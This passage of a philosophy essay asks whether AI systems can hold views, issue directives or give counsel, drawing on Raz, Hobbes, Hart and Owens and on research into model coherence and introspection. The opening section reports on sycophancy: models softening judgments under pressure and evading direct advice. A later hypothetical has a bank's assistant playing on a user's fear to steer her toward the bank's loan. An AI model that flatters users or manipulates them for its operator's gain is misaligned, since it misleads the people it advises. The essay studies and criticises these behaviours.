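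*ELEPHANT* also scores longer replies, partly by whether they affirm the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this scoring counts warmth as sycophancy and misses cases where a model weakens an earlier judgment under pressure. The objection is a good one here, because a doctor who tells a frightened patient that his fear is understandable has not changed her diagnosis. Vagueness matters more than warmth, because a reply that lists considerations and recommends nothing expresses no view about what the user should do. On ordinary requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues found that models avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people. Holding back may still be wise when the model has heard only one side.

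### Coherence across many choices

Someone with views about conduct usually has fairly stable priorities, which show up over many decisions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for such priorities in language models by testing whether a single utility function could fit their choices across many scenarios. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and choices fit it if the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

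Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Three options allow eight patterns of choice, and two of them are circular, so random answers would be coherent three times out of four. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and random answers would fit a single ranking only about once in ten million attempts, so coherence over many choices is very unlikely to be luck.

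*Utility Engineering* also considers whether models treat risk coherently. If an outcome is worth 10 to a model and getting nothing is worth 0, an even chance of that outcome should be worth 5, and the model should prefer a certain outcome worth 6. The paper reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and takes this as evidence that models have value systems and don't merely repeat opinions.

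In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more sceptical about measuring models' values. They examined surveys that researchers use to compare a model's values with those of different cultures. They tested whether the results were stable when the survey's design changed, whether a model's alignment with a culture on some issues predicted its alignment on others, and whether prompts could reliably make the model represent a particular culture. They found significant limitations in the surveys and called for more checks.

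The two findings can both be true. Suppose a model chooses honesty over loyalty 95% of the time when honesty comes first in the question and 45% of the time when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it chooses honesty 70% of the time, which fits a ranking that puts honesty above loyalty. But a user asks her question in only one order, and the advice she gets depends heavily on that order. A coherent average is therefore evidence of a general tendency, but not of a stable view about her case.

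Even a perfectly coherent system might not hold a view about what people ought to do. The navigation app ranks every route by travel time, so its rankings are never circular, but this doesn't give it a view about what drivers ought to do. A utility function describes what a system favours, whereas a judgment about other people's reasons should vary with their circumstances. An assistant that always ranked saving money above helping relatives would be coherent, but it would ignore much of what the woman told it about her brother.

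A model's consistent preferences may also depend on features that are not reasons. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models responded to dilemmas about people with different protected attributes (characteristics such as race or sex). They found significant biases in all nine. The models may still hold views, as a prejudiced official does, but a regular pattern of choices is not itself evidence that a model has weighed the considerations it ought to weigh.

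Larger models are more consistent on some tests but not on others. Lee and colleagues found fewer double "no" answers from the larger model in each of three families, with the rate falling from 49.1% for Llama-3.1-8B to 11.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. This agrees with *Utility Engineering*. Cheng and colleagues found no consistent relationship with size, and their small and large Llama models cleared both narrators about equally often. The results probably differ because the tests do. Both versions of the deer dilemma contain the same possible outcomes, which a more capable model may be better at recognising. In a Reddit quarrel, the two sides give different accounts, and greater ability does not supply the details a narrator has left out.

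### Whether a stated judgment reflects what drives the output

The experiments so far compare a model's answers with each other. Representationalists would also look inside the model for what produces the advice. Suppose the assistant tells the woman to lend the money and gives as its reason that her brother once helped her. If that reason played no part in producing the reply, the explanation is a plausible story added afterwards.

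*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether models can report on their own internal states. The researchers told a model that they might insert a "thought" into its activations, which are the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. On some trials they added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while on control trials they added nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed the insertion and named the concept, and some other models did so less often.

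In the example with capital letters, Claude reported the insertion immediately, so it could not have inferred it from repeated mentions of shouting in its own later text. But Claude also described the thought as unnaturally intense. According to the paper, such details may be embellishments with no basis in the model's internal states, so a report can be right about the main point even when its details are invented.

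The control trials are essential because a model that always claimed to notice something would be right whenever the researchers had inserted a concept. The follow-up study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) told the model in the prompt that half of the trials would be controls. It also scored noticing an insertion separately from naming the right concept, so a model that reported an unrelated thought did not get full credit.

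These experiments show that some models can sometimes accurately report states that researchers have planted in them. Accurately explaining its advice is harder for a model, because it would have to identify which of many ordinary considerations affected its answer, and how much. Success with a planted word shows that some reports depend on internal states, but we can't assume that explanations of advice do.

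In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated which internal states a model can put into words. The blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that their method measures the average effect of each pattern of activity on the model's eventual output across many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to express, whether or not it does. An outside commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), locates these representations in the network's intermediate layers.

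The comparison is with a theory that a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest goes on automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that we can describe, control and reason with this part of human thought. This matters for the view condition because a model with a similar arrangement might use the same states for both reasoning and reporting. If it does, its stated reasons could sometimes be the ones it used. Whether such a model would be conscious is a separate question.

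This method could help test the AI agent. Suppose the agent withdrew its instruction to the freelancer after learning that Mill Road was dangerous. Researchers could look for a representation of danger to her that was active before the withdrawal message appeared, then suppress it and see whether the agent still withdrew the instruction. It would be good evidence that a consideration about her had affected the decision if suppressing this representation changed the outcome but suppressing a representation of the Friday deadline did not. Researchers would still have to rule out that the danger mattered only because it might delay the photograph.

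A model could fail at introspection and still have views. Krügel and colleagues found that people who received ChatGPT's advice underestimated how much it had influenced their moral judgments. These people held opinions while being partly wrong about why they held them. If the assistant likewise misreports why it advised the loan, the woman may rebut the reason it gave her and find that the advice does not change, because something else produced it.

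## Directives that are only presented as someone's view

Raz's condition covers a directive that is merely presented as someone's view of how people ought to act, as well as one that expresses a real view. Language models are very good at producing text that reads like a considered judgment, so on a generous reading of the condition, a system with no views could still issue directives. Experiments on whether models hold views would then matter less.

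### Why Raz needs the weaker half

Leiter quotes Raz as complaining that Dworkin's unenacted principles were not even "presented as expressing" a judgment. This suggests that Raz would have accepted principles that were merely presented as expressing one.

Ordinary legislation shows why a directive need only be presented as someone's view. Suppose half of a parliament wants a speed limit of 30 and the other half wants 50, and they settle on 40 because nothing else will pass. Perhaps no member thinks 40 is the right limit. The members may well think drivers ought to keep to 40 once it is the law, but that is a view about obeying the law, not about what the law should be. If every rule had to express a view that someone actually held, this limit could not have authority, and neither could many other compromises. Raz was looking for conditions that ordinary statutes meet and Dworkin's unenacted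 principles do not, so he could not exclude compromises.

A directive's presentation as someone's view need not be sincere. A minister who closes a market to help his brother still issues an order, and an arbitrator who settles a dispute between neighbours by drawing "60–40" out of a hat, then announces it as his considered judgment, still makes an award. If the neighbours learn about the hat, they may disregard the award, as they could if he had been drunk. But they would still say that he had made an award and had done his job badly.

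### Who presents it, and as whose view

Suppose a prankster pins a convincing closure notice to the harbour office door and signs it with the harbour master's name. The notice presents closing the harbour as her view, but skippers who sail breach no duty, because she has not closed the harbour. Presenting something as her view can make it her directive only if she or someone acting for her presents it.

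Officials usually present directives on behalf of institutions. *The Official Point of View and the Official Claim to Authority* describes officials as institutional agents who present law as authoritative from an objective point of view. That point of view also commits them to pursuing what would make the law legitimate. If that is right, a judge who thinks a statute is foolish can still present it as what people ought to follow, because she speaks as an official.

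Raz sometimes refers to the views of legal institutions and sometimes to those of officials. The difference matters for machines, although Smith remarks in *Must the Law Be Capable of Possessing Authority?* that it doesn't matter for his purposes. Suppose the child-welfare office automatically writes to every family with a score of 8 or more: "We have decided that you should attend a meeting." Even if no official has considered the family's case, the managers set up the system to send these letters on the office's behalf. The office has therefore presented it as its view that the family should attend, so the letter meets the weaker half of the condition.

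The view must also belong to someone who could hold it. A newspaper editor might reprint old horoscopes at random under the name of an invented astrologer. "Do not sign contracts on Tuesday" then appears as the astrologer's view, but the astrologer does not exist and so cannot have issued a directive, and the editor does not claim the view as her own.

### Custom and bills that nobody has read

Raz argued in 1985 that a custom can meet the condition even though nobody issues it, because it can hardly avoid reflecting what most of the population think people ought to do, even if they never set out to make law. Suppose that on one stretch of coast the first boat to reach a shoal has the right to fish it, though nobody ever decided this. The fishing crews think latecomers should keep away, so the custom expresses a view that many people really hold, and nobody has to present it as one.

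This answer works less well for a custom that has outlived people's belief in it. Each crew may privately think that sharing would be better and follow the rule only because it assumes the others believe in it. Nobody then holds the view behind the rule, but the crews still present it as someone's view when they reproach latecomers, and a court that enforced the custom would do the same.

Comparing a language model's advice to custom can help defend machine authority only when the advice is a general rule that people already accept. The model learned from what a great many people have written about how to behave, so "You should keep your promises" may reflect a widely held view. But those people have not judged whether a particular woman should lend her brother money.

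Legislators who vote for bills they have not read pose a different difficulty, because they make law without knowing its content. In "Intention in Interpretation" (1996), Raz argues that a legislator need only intend the text before her to become law, with the meaning that her country's legal conventions give to such texts. She can intend this without knowing what that meaning is, just as someone can sign a contract unread and intend to be bound by its terms.

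Raz requires at least this much because giving a particular body the power to make law would have little point if its intentions did not affect the law it made. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* raises a similar worry that, if a legislature could not have intentions, its laws would have at most the formal legitimacy that comes from passing through a procedure, and nothing would connect their substance to the legislature. Raz also holds that anyone who follows legislation must interpret it as reflecting the lawmaker's intention. *The Authoritative Intention Thesis* calls this claim appealing but rejects his arguments for it.

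A member of parliament can have Raz's minimal intention without having a view about how people ought to act. If she votes for a 200-page bill because her party told her to, she intends page 150 to become law, but she may have no opinion about what it requires. Page 150 meets the view condition only because a parliament that enacts a bill presents everything in it as what people ought to do. To account for page 150, Raz therefore needs both the members' intention, which makes the text the parliament's own, and the weaker half of the view condition, which lets the text count as a directive even though no member has considered it.

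### The ordinance in Porto Alegre

In 2023, Porto Alegre councilman Ramiro Rosário had ChatGPT draft an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. ChatGPT produced the draft within seconds, with justifications, and Rabanos and Spaić report that he did not substantially change it. He later said the proposal would not have reached a vote if he had revealed its origin. He thought it would be unfair to residents to risk losing the measure just because an AI system had written it.

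Rosário presumably thought that residents should not have to pay, as did any councillors who read the draft and agreed with it. Once the council enacted the text, it was also the council's view, in the way any ordinance is. This is true whether or not ChatGPT had a view about water meters. The council could equally have adopted a draft by a lobbyist who thought the measure foolish and wrote it for the fee.

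It is less clear whose view the details of such a text express. Suppose a draft contains a deadline that the prompt did not mention and that no councillor notices. No person has judged that the deadline is right, but the council presents it as binding, along with the rest of the text it enacted. The same is true of page 150 of the unread bill.

Rosário's concealment does not change this. His colleagues might have voted differently if they had known about ChatGPT, but they knew which text they were making law. If he had secretly replaced the text after the vote, the new wording would not have been the council's directive.

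The same year, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold was open about using ChatGPT to help write a bill. The bill includes a request that readers attribute any errors to its human authors and not to the language model. This makes clear that the proposal is theirs, even though a model supplied some of the words.

### Law without intention

Rabanos and Spaić draw a more radical conclusion from such cases. They ask whether AI systems can make law before asking whether these systems should, since many legal philosophers think making law requires intention.

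They distinguish three kinds of intention. A type intention is an intention to produce a certain kind of thing, such as a rulebook. A token intention is an intention to produce a particular one, such as a rulebook with a specific text about how students should behave in the canteen. A causal intention is an intention to change what people do. A legislator may have one kind without the others. She might pass a statute to bring her country's law into line with an international organisation's rules, without intending to change anyone's behaviour. A teacher might write out a complete statute as a classroom example without intending to make law.

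They argue that language models have none of these intentions. They see no evidence of an inner life in the models' behaviour, and they cite *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, which concluded that no AI system at the time was conscious. They still call the models agents, because the models can produce text and take actions fairly autonomously. The argument doesn't fully support the conclusion, since a system might have intentions without being conscious. The pattern that represented "rabbit" before Claude wrote its rhyme looks like at least a small token intention, because it concerned the particular text to come. But it gives no reason to think that a model can have the type intention to make law, which would require the model to understand its text as more than a text.

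If lawmaking does require intention, the people who use a model might supply it. Rabanos and Spaić consider how far they could. A drafter who uses a model for research and checks the result is still the author, although some passages may have no token intention behind them. Someone who only writes a prompt, as Rosário did, has the type intention and the causal intention, but nobody intended the particular words. Rabanos and Spaić also imagine a system that makes law without any prompt, in which case no human would supply the intention. The legal philosopher Gerald Postema discussed this possibility in *Law's Rule* (2022).

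They prefer to deny that lawmaking requires intention, and they draw support from three bodies of work. Some philosophers of artefacts hold that a thing's function can come from how people use it rather than from what its maker intended. The Swedish legal philosopher Karl Olivecrona called laws "independent imperatives". He thought that a command requires a personal relationship between two people, whereas a statute works because officials have labelled it "law" by a certain procedure and people respond to the label. Francesca Poggi argues that legislators share an intention to follow a procedure and approve a text, but not an intention to express a particular norm by it. Readers of statutes assume that legislators have the second intention, and legal practice depends on this assumption.

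Rabanos and Spaić end with a thought experiment. A tribe with no formal rules finds a book containing only prescriptions, and its members decide at a meeting to live by it. The chieftain settles disputes by the book, and children learn from it how to behave. One member then discovers that the text came from a thousand cats jumping on typewriters in the woods. Their keeper had copied out whatever seemed sensible until there was enough for a book. The member runs home shouting that the law is dead, but Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong. They conclude that a language model's output can count as law, even if no human prompted it, provided that it functions as law.

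He is wrong, but the example shows only that a text can become law even if nobody intended to make law when it was written. The tribe read the book, met, and resolved to live by it, so its members intended to make the text their law. They also presented its rules to one another as how they ought to act. As in Porto Alegre, the directive came from the people who adopted the text, and Raz could accept this without giving up his condition or the minimal intention he requires.

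A harder case for Raz would be a town that resolves to treat whatever a system publishes each morning as law, unread. When the town passes the resolution, no text exists yet for anyone to intend to enact. Leiter's distinction also applies, since the resolution expresses the townspeople's view that they should follow the system but not a view about any particular rule. Still, the town has presented each rule in advance as one that people ought to follow, which may satisfy the weaker half of Raz's condition, that a directive be presented as someone's view. Raz could accept this and still reject Dworkin's principles, because the system's rules are at least stated, while a principle nobody has formulated has not been presented as anyone's view. If the town's arrangement works, the authority belongs to the town, which can repeal the resolution.

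Rabanos and Spaić's removal of the author also creates a problem. If no intention fixes what a text means, readers have to give it a meaning, and Olivecrona thought that they do so by making evaluations that are not objective. Rabanos and Spaić reply that judges already choose between possible meanings in this way. That may show that such texts can be law, but if people must decide how they ought to act to find out what a rule requires, the rule fails Raz's identification condition. It would then be law that cannot have authority in Raz's sense, and Smith and Martin already regard such law as possible.

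### A tree with a loudspeaker

Suppose someone fixes a loudspeaker to a tree and then leaves the country for good. Every hour the loudspeaker plays one of a thousand recordings at random, and nobody now vouches for any of them. One of the recordings is "I have considered the matter, and walkers should cross the stream here."

On the weakest readings, this tree meets all of Raz's capacity conditions. Somebody chose the recordings for their conventional meaning, so the tree communicates. A walker can tell what the order is without weighing the reasons for crossing the stream. The words also present the order as somebody's considered view. Yet the tree is no better a candidate for authority than it was without the loudspeaker, so if these readings are right, the conditions exclude too little.

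The randomness is not what disqualifies the tree, because an order picked at random can still be someone's directive. Suppose a ranger sets the loudspeaker to play one of two recordings at random, "take the north path" or "take the south path", to stop either path from wearing out. She puts up a notice telling walkers to do as it says. She has no opinion about which path a particular walker should take, but she has presented each order as one to follow.

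*The Nature of Authority* would exclude the first tree because it requires authoritative tellings to come from personal, rationally competent beings. But the word "personal" could rule out machines before anyone has examined what they can do. It is enough to require, more narrowly, that whoever presents a directive as a view be able to hold views about how others ought to act. The tree lacks this ability, but the corrupt minister, the arbitrator with the hat and the legislator who has not read page 150 all have it, although they did not use it on these occasions.

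Raz did not state this requirement, but his dependence thesis supports it. A directive should rest on its subjects' reasons, so it must make sense to ask whether whoever issued it weighed those reasons well. We can ask this about the minister, who did not weigh them well, but with the abandoned loudspeaker there is no one to ask about.

A defender of machine authority might propose a less demanding condition, that the process behind a directive must respond to people's reasons, whether or not anything in that process holds a view. This would exclude the random tree and admit a navigation app whose recordings said "I think you should turn left". But it would also exclude the arbitrator's award, because drawing a figure from a hat does not respond to anyone's reasons. She could reply that the arbitrator is able to respond to reasons, even if he did not do so this time. Her condition would then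 also depend on what the presenter is able to do, and the remaining disagreement would be over whether anything that responds to reasons as the app does is able to hold a view.

The actual app fails more simply, because "Turn left" does not present anyone's view and the company's terms of use leave the decision to the driver. The AI agent's message about the shop in Mill Road can meet the weaker half of the condition, that a directive be presented as someone's view, if the firm has arranged for the agent to give instructions in its name. No employee needs to have thought about Mill Road, just as the ranger does not need to have thought about the particular walker.

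Nobody has adopted the assistant's reply to the woman whose brother wants a loan. If it says "I think you should talk to him first", the reply meets the condition only if the assistant can hold views about how others ought to act. Theories of belief disagree about whether it can. If it can, the weaker half of the condition, which requires only that a directive be presented as someone's view, also covers replies that do not express the assistant's real view, such as those it gives while playing the bank's strict money coach. If it cannot, its reply fails the condition even with the words "I think", as the tree's would, however much better the assistant's advice is.

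## Hobbes's line between counsel and command, applied to machine utterances

Even if the assistant has no authority over the woman whose brother wants a loan, its reply may still be good advice. The wording alone doesn't show whether the reply is an order or advice. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes complains that people confuse commands with counsel because "do this" can express either. He thinks nearly everyone can tell them apart once they know who is speaking, to whom, and on what occasion. "Add the eggs" is not an order in a recipe. A boss who says "You might like to be at your desk by nine" is probably giving one.

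Hobbes takes his examples from the Bible. Jesus tells his disciples to fetch an ass and her colt from a village, and Hobbes classes this as a command because their reason for going is that their master wants it. He classes "Sell all thou hast" as counsel because the reason for doing so is the hearer's own benefit, treasure in heaven.

### Will, benefit and prior obligation

Hobbes defines a command as telling someone to act "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". He defines counsel as telling someone to act for reasons drawn from that person's own benefit. These definitions, and the further differences Hobbes derives from them, give three tests: what reason the speaker offers, whose benefit he professes to seek, and whether the hearer is already obliged to obey him.

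The benefit test concerns what the speaker professes. Hobbes writes that a counsellor "pretendeth" the hearer's good "whatsoever he intendeth", and in the English of his time, to pretend meant to put something forward, truly or falsely. So a broker who dishonestly recommends worthless shares to a widow as a sound investment has still given her counsel. According to Hobbes, a commander professes his own benefit because his will is the only reason he offers, and everyone's will aims at some good to himself.

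Obligation usually comes from a covenant, an agreement to do something later, so someone who has covenanted to obey is obliged to do as she is told. Hobbes argues that nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the hearer alone. If she covenants to follow it, he adds, it becomes a command. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, he says that law is a command to someone "formerly obliged to obey". In chapter 6, he relies on obligation alone, so "do this" is a command if the hearer is obliged to do it, and otherwise it is counsel or a "prayer", meaning a request.

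In *De Cive*, an earlier book, Hobbes defines counsel as something people follow because of the thing advised, and command as something they obey because of the commander's will. He mentions benefit only afterwards, in a list of further differences. Others are that following a law is a duty while following counsel is a free choice, and that a person can dismiss her counsellor but not her legislator.

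The blog post *Thomas Hobbes on Counsel vs. Command* (2025) points out that the emphasis on benefit in *Leviathan* is hard to reconcile with the Ten Commandments. Hobbes calls them commands because people have a duty to obey the will of God, their king. But breaking them presumably does God no harm, and Hobbes classes "Repent, and be baptized" as counsel because God gains nothing from it. In Exodus, the commandment to honour one's parents comes with a reason, that the hearer may live long in the land, so the benefit test would make it counsel.

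The benefit test also doesn't obviously account for benefits to third parties. The woman might lend the money for her brother's sake, and the caseworker investigates for a child's sake. Advice to do either need not appeal to the benefit of the speaker or the hearer. Hobbes could reply that everyone acts for some good to herself, so good advice must eventually show the hearer some good to herself. The definition in *De Cive* doesn't depend on this doubtful psychology, since the brother's need is part of the thing advised. The other two tests are therefore better guides to whether something is a command, although the benefit test is still useful for judging counsellors.

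### What a commander intends

H. L. A. Hart thought Hobbes had noticed that a commander intends his will to guide the hearer in place of her own deliberation, a point Jeremy Bentham later missed. Bentham treated a command as a statement about the speaker's wishes, so that "Kill the robber" was short for "It is my will that you kill the robber". In "Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons" (1982; published in Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, 1997), Hart argues that a commander wants more than to make his wishes known. He doesn't even intend his will to be the hearer's strongest reason, because she would then still be weighing reasons. Hart calls a reason meant to replace deliberation peremptory, after a term in Roman law for procedural steps that cut off further argument. Peremptory reasons closely resemble Raz's exclusionary reasons, and Hart credits Raz's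 work with helping him see the importance of Hobbes's remark.

Commands also give what Hart calls content-independent reasons. An officer can tell soldiers to march, dig a trench or paint a fence, and in each case he intends the order itself to be a reason to act. By contrast, someone who closes a window because she is cold has a reason that depends on what closing it does. Hart regards threats as a fallback for hearers who don't accept the order itself as a reason. INFLIBNET's textbook module *The Philosophy of HLA Hart* illustrates this by contrasting a general who commands a sergeant with a robber who orders a bank cashier to hand over money.

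A hearer can treat something as a peremptory reason even though nobody has commanded her. A driver who turns left whenever her app plays "turn left" does not deliberate, and she would turn right just as readily if it played "turn right". Hart finds the same pattern in people's reliance on experts. People have accepted claims because Aristotle made them, without examining the evidence, though they had no obligation to believe him. The driver's habit may likewise show only that she trusts the app. She is following a command only if somebody intended to replace her deliberation, and the app's developers leave the decision to her in their terms of use.

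Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, objects that Hobbes's definition fails to separate commands from requests. A friend who asks for help moving house may also offer no reason except that he is asking. His request may even create a duty, since loyalty sometimes requires people to help their friends. Owens distinguishes commands from requests by how the duty arises. To command people is to "communicate the intention of hereby putting them under an obligation to do it". A friend's request, if it binds, does so because of the friendship and the importance of what he asks for. If he told his friends that he was imposing a duty on them just by saying so, they would be puzzled and might refuse.

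The same distinction applies to advice. A patient may have a duty to follow her doctor's advice because she promised her insurance company she would. Owens denies that this makes the advice an order, because the duty doesn't come from the doctor's declaring it. His view seems to improve on Hobbes's claim that a covenant turns counsel into command. Suppose the woman promises her husband to follow whatever budget the assistant recommends. She now owes it to her husband to follow it, but the assistant has not commanded her to do anything.

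Hart and Owens both refer to the speaker's intention, but the speaker need not actually have that intention, as the harbour master's unread closure notice illustrated. Hart imagines a sadistic sergeant-major who gives a forgetful recruit order after order, hoping that he will fail to carry them out and be punished. Hart doubts that these are fully commands and treats them as dependent on the normal kind, in which the speaker wants the order carried out. The recruit would still be unwise to ignore them, and would probably breach his duty if he did.

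### Raz's arbitrator under Hobbes's tests

The tests give conflicting results for the authorities that interested Raz. His arbitrator decides on the basis of the neighbours' reasons and not for his own advantage, so he is a counsellor by the benefit test, as is every legitimate authority that does its job, on Raz's account. But one neighbour owes 60% of the repair because the arbitrator has ruled that he does, and the arbitrator need not persuade him that the figure is right, so the award is a command by the will test. It is also a command by the obligation test, since the neighbours agreed beforehand to accept it, and by Owens's definition, since the arbitrator makes it to settle what each neighbour must pay.

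Hobbes and Raz disagree more deeply about people who have made no such agreement. The normal justification thesis could give someone authority over them just because following her would help them conform better to their reasons. Hobbes would call her only an excellent counsellor. In chapter 26 he says that writers' opinions, however true, do not become law without the commonwealth's authority, and that a learned lawyer's advice about a dispute is only advice until a judge has ruled. The 2025 blog post quotes a similar line from his dialogue on the common law: "it is not wisdom, but authority that makes law".

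Hobbes's distinction gives sceptics about machine authority a simpler argument than Raz's account does. For Hobbes, a program that judged everyone's reasons perfectly would be an excellent counsellor, but nobody would have a duty to follow it unless they had first taken on a duty to obey. Raz's account is therefore more promising for defenders of machine authority, because it allows reliability to help justify authority. They would have to reject Hobbes's view that political obligation comes from covenant, as many philosophers do for reasons unrelated to machines.

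### Whether a machine has a will

Hobbes means something fairly modest by "will", so an arbitrator's award can be his will even if he doesn't care who pays for the wall. In chapter 6 he describes deliberation as an alternation of appetites and aversions, hopes and fears, which continues until the person either acts or gives up the idea as impossible. The last appetite before the act is the will. If a swimmer wants to jump into a cold lake, shrinks back, wants to jump again and then jumps, that last desire was his will. Animals go through the same alternation, so Hobbes concludes that they deliberate and have wills too. He rejects the definition of will as "rational appetite", because then no one could voluntarily act against reason.

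Having a will in Hobbes's sense requires much less than meeting Raz's view condition. A sheepdog that blocks a walker at a farm gate has a will to keep him out, but no opinion about what he has reason to do. So a machine could have such a will even if it had no views about how people ought to act.

Hobbes's materialism removes one obvious objection to machines having a will, that they are only matter in motion. He thought appetites were motions too, small beginnings of movement inside the body towards whatever caused them. In the introduction to *Leviathan* he asks why we should not say that watches and other automata have an artificial life. But he also says the motion of appetite seems to strengthen the "vital" motions that keep an animal going, such as breathing, circulation and digestion, and that pleasure is how we experience it. It is hard to find a counterpart to these in a navigation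 app, which would run exactly as before if every driver ignored it.

The app's search for a route resembles deliberation only superficially. The program compares partial routes and discards slower ones until it finds the fastest, then plays a phrase. If that were enough for a will, a machine that sorts coins by size might have one too. The risk-scoring program does not even alternate between options.

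The AI agent comes closer. If photographs are late, the model may generate text in favour of waiting, then of sending a reminder, then of hiring someone else, before the surrounding program carries out one of these. This looks like Hobbes's sequence of inclinations ending in an act, although the passages of text may not correspond to anything he would have called an appetite. Hobbes warns that words are not certain signs of a passion, since people can use them without having it. He thinks the better signs are a person's face, movements and actions, and the aims we otherwise know him to have. An agent has no face, so we would have to look at its actions and aims. Persistent, flexible efforts to get the photographs would be somewhat stronger evidence of a will than the statement "I really want these photographs".

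### Who the author is

The sheepdog's will does not oblige the walker to stay out. To explain how one person's words can bind another, Hobbes distinguishes between an author, who owns certain words and actions, and an actor, who speaks or acts with the author's authority. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, he says that a rector can represent a church, and an overseer a bridge. But inanimate things cannot be authors, so the bridge cannot authorise its overseer, who gets his authority to look after it from the people who own or govern it.

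The comparison with machines is imperfect because the overseer is a person who speaks for a bridge, whereas the AI agent sends messages on behalf of a firm. Hobbes did not consider an inanimate thing in the overseer's position. But if the agent is inanimate in his sense, it cannot be the author of the instructions it issues, and any authority they have must come from the people who own or run the firm.

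Having a will would not necessarily make the agent an author either. Hobbes thinks animals have wills, but he says in chapter 14 that people cannot make covenants with them, because animals do not understand speech and so cannot accept a promise. Authorship must therefore require more than a will. If a freelancer promised to obey the agent itself, the agent would need to be able to accept her promise. A language model can generate "I accept", but whether that counts as acceptance depends on the dispute over whether machines perform speech acts. Hobbes applies a similar condition to subjects. He says in chapter 26 that there is no law over animals, young children or madmen, because they never had the power to make a covenant or understand its consequences.

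It is easier to explain how a person or firm could command through a machine. Few subjects hear a king give an order, but Hobbes explains in *De Cive* why they can still rely on the secretaries and heralds who publish his edicts. The king constantly employs these officers and has never disowned them, and people who disregard what they publish suffer for it. His continued toleration of the officers is a sign of his will. By the same reasoning, a firm shows freelancers that its AI agent's messages express its will if it lets the agent assign work every day, pays those who comply and stops using the rest, even if no manager reads the messages.

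Hobbes also separates verifying a command from authorising it. Seals and public registers verify that an order came from the sovereign, but only the sovereign's command gives it authority. He worries that private men with enough force may publish whatever they like as law. A message from the firm's usual account is good evidence that the firm has authorised it, but if a hacker has taken over the agent, the message doesn't bind the freelancer, just as the prankster's notice didn't bind the skippers.

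### The same words in different settings

A navigation app's "turn left" is counsel to a tourist in a hired car by two of the tests. The route is supposed to benefit her by taking her to the destination she chose, and she has no obligation to follow it. The will test doesn't make the instruction a command, because nobody is offering his will as her reason to turn, but it doesn't clearly make it counsel either. Her reason is that the route is quick, and the app may show that it saves twelve minutes.

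Suppose the same app runs in a delivery van, and the driver's contract requires her to follow the displayed route. When the app plays "turn left", she learns what her employer has ordered her to do. She is already obliged to follow the route, and her employer does not expect her to be convinced that it is the best. The recording and the software are the same in both vehicles.

The caseworker's score is not an imperative, but under the managers' rule she can learn from an 8 that she has a duty to investigate. Without that rule, the score would be counsel, and not very good counsel by Hobbes's standards. He thinks counsellors should set out the consequences of an action as briefly as the evidence allows, so that the person deciding can see the truth for herself. They should not argue merely from examples or the authority of books. An unexplained 8 gives the caseworker no consequences to examine.

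For most business, Hobbes prefers the counsellor with the most experience, but where there are infallible rules, as geometry provides for buildings and machines, he thinks no amount of experience can equal the advice of someone who has found the rule. Finding the fastest route through a network with known travel times is such a problem. But a navigation app uses estimated travel times, so a taxi driver who knows that a school is about to let out may still give better counsel.

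The assistant is the clearest case of counsel. The woman asked for its advice, it can explain that her brother may be hiding larger debts, and she may close the conversation whenever she likes. Hobbes holds that nobody can claim a right to be another person's counsellor, so an assistant that sent her unrequested messages about her family's finances would overstep even if its advice was good. He also calls the person who asks for counsel its "author" and concludes that she cannot fairly punish the counsellor for giving it, though the commonwealth may punish counsel to break the law.

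None of this shows that the assistant is a counsellor in every respect. Hobbes's definition refers to a man who speaks, and doubts about whether a language model can mean anything apply to advice as well as to orders. But if the reasons in the reply are sound, the woman can act on them whether or not anybody has counselled her.

### Advice pressed for someone else's gain

Hobbes defines exhortation as counsel "vehemently pressed." The speaker appeals to the hearers' passions and common opinions, using metaphors, examples and other devices of oratory, instead of reasoning strictly from the consequences of the action. Hobbes infers that such a speaker is mainly serving himself, since the hearers did not need the urging to understand the advice. He says that people who exhort when their job is to advise are corrupt counsellors even if their advice is good, just as a judge who takes money for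 a just sentence is not a just judge.

Suppose Max, the bank's strict money coach, warns the woman that lending to family "tears homes apart", asks whether she wants to lose her brother for good, and then mentions that the bank could lend him the money at 9%. The warning may be sensible, but it plays on her fear, the bank profits if she follows it, and she asked for advice about her own decision. This closely fits exhortation, except that the bank gains rather than Max. If Max has no interests, it can't be bribed, and the corrupt counsellor is the bank, which uses Max to exhort her.

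Vehemence and self-interest can also occur separately, which weakens Hobbes's inference from one to the other. An assistant that urges a user with chest pain to call an ambulance immediately is being vehement for the user's benefit. Calm, well-organised replies might consistently favour products that earn the company commission. For machines, the company's interest is a better warning sign than an excited tone, and it may be easier for outsiders to establish. They can look at how the company makes money and test whether its assistant's recommendations change when the commission does.

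Hobbes thought exhortation had a place only in speeches to a crowd, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the speaker's reasons. This is less reassuring about AI assistants than it seems, even though people usually consult them alone and can question them for as long as they like. A company that adjusts its assistant changes the advice in millions of private conversations, and no user can see what the others received. If the woman interrupted Max, the same system would also write the reply, which might answer her objection honestly or press the bank's case more skilfully.

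The rules that AI companies publish for their assistants mostly describe the kind of counsellor Hobbes approved of. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concern about a choice, but it should generally favour the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user. In late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own or treating OpenAI's revenue as an end in itself.

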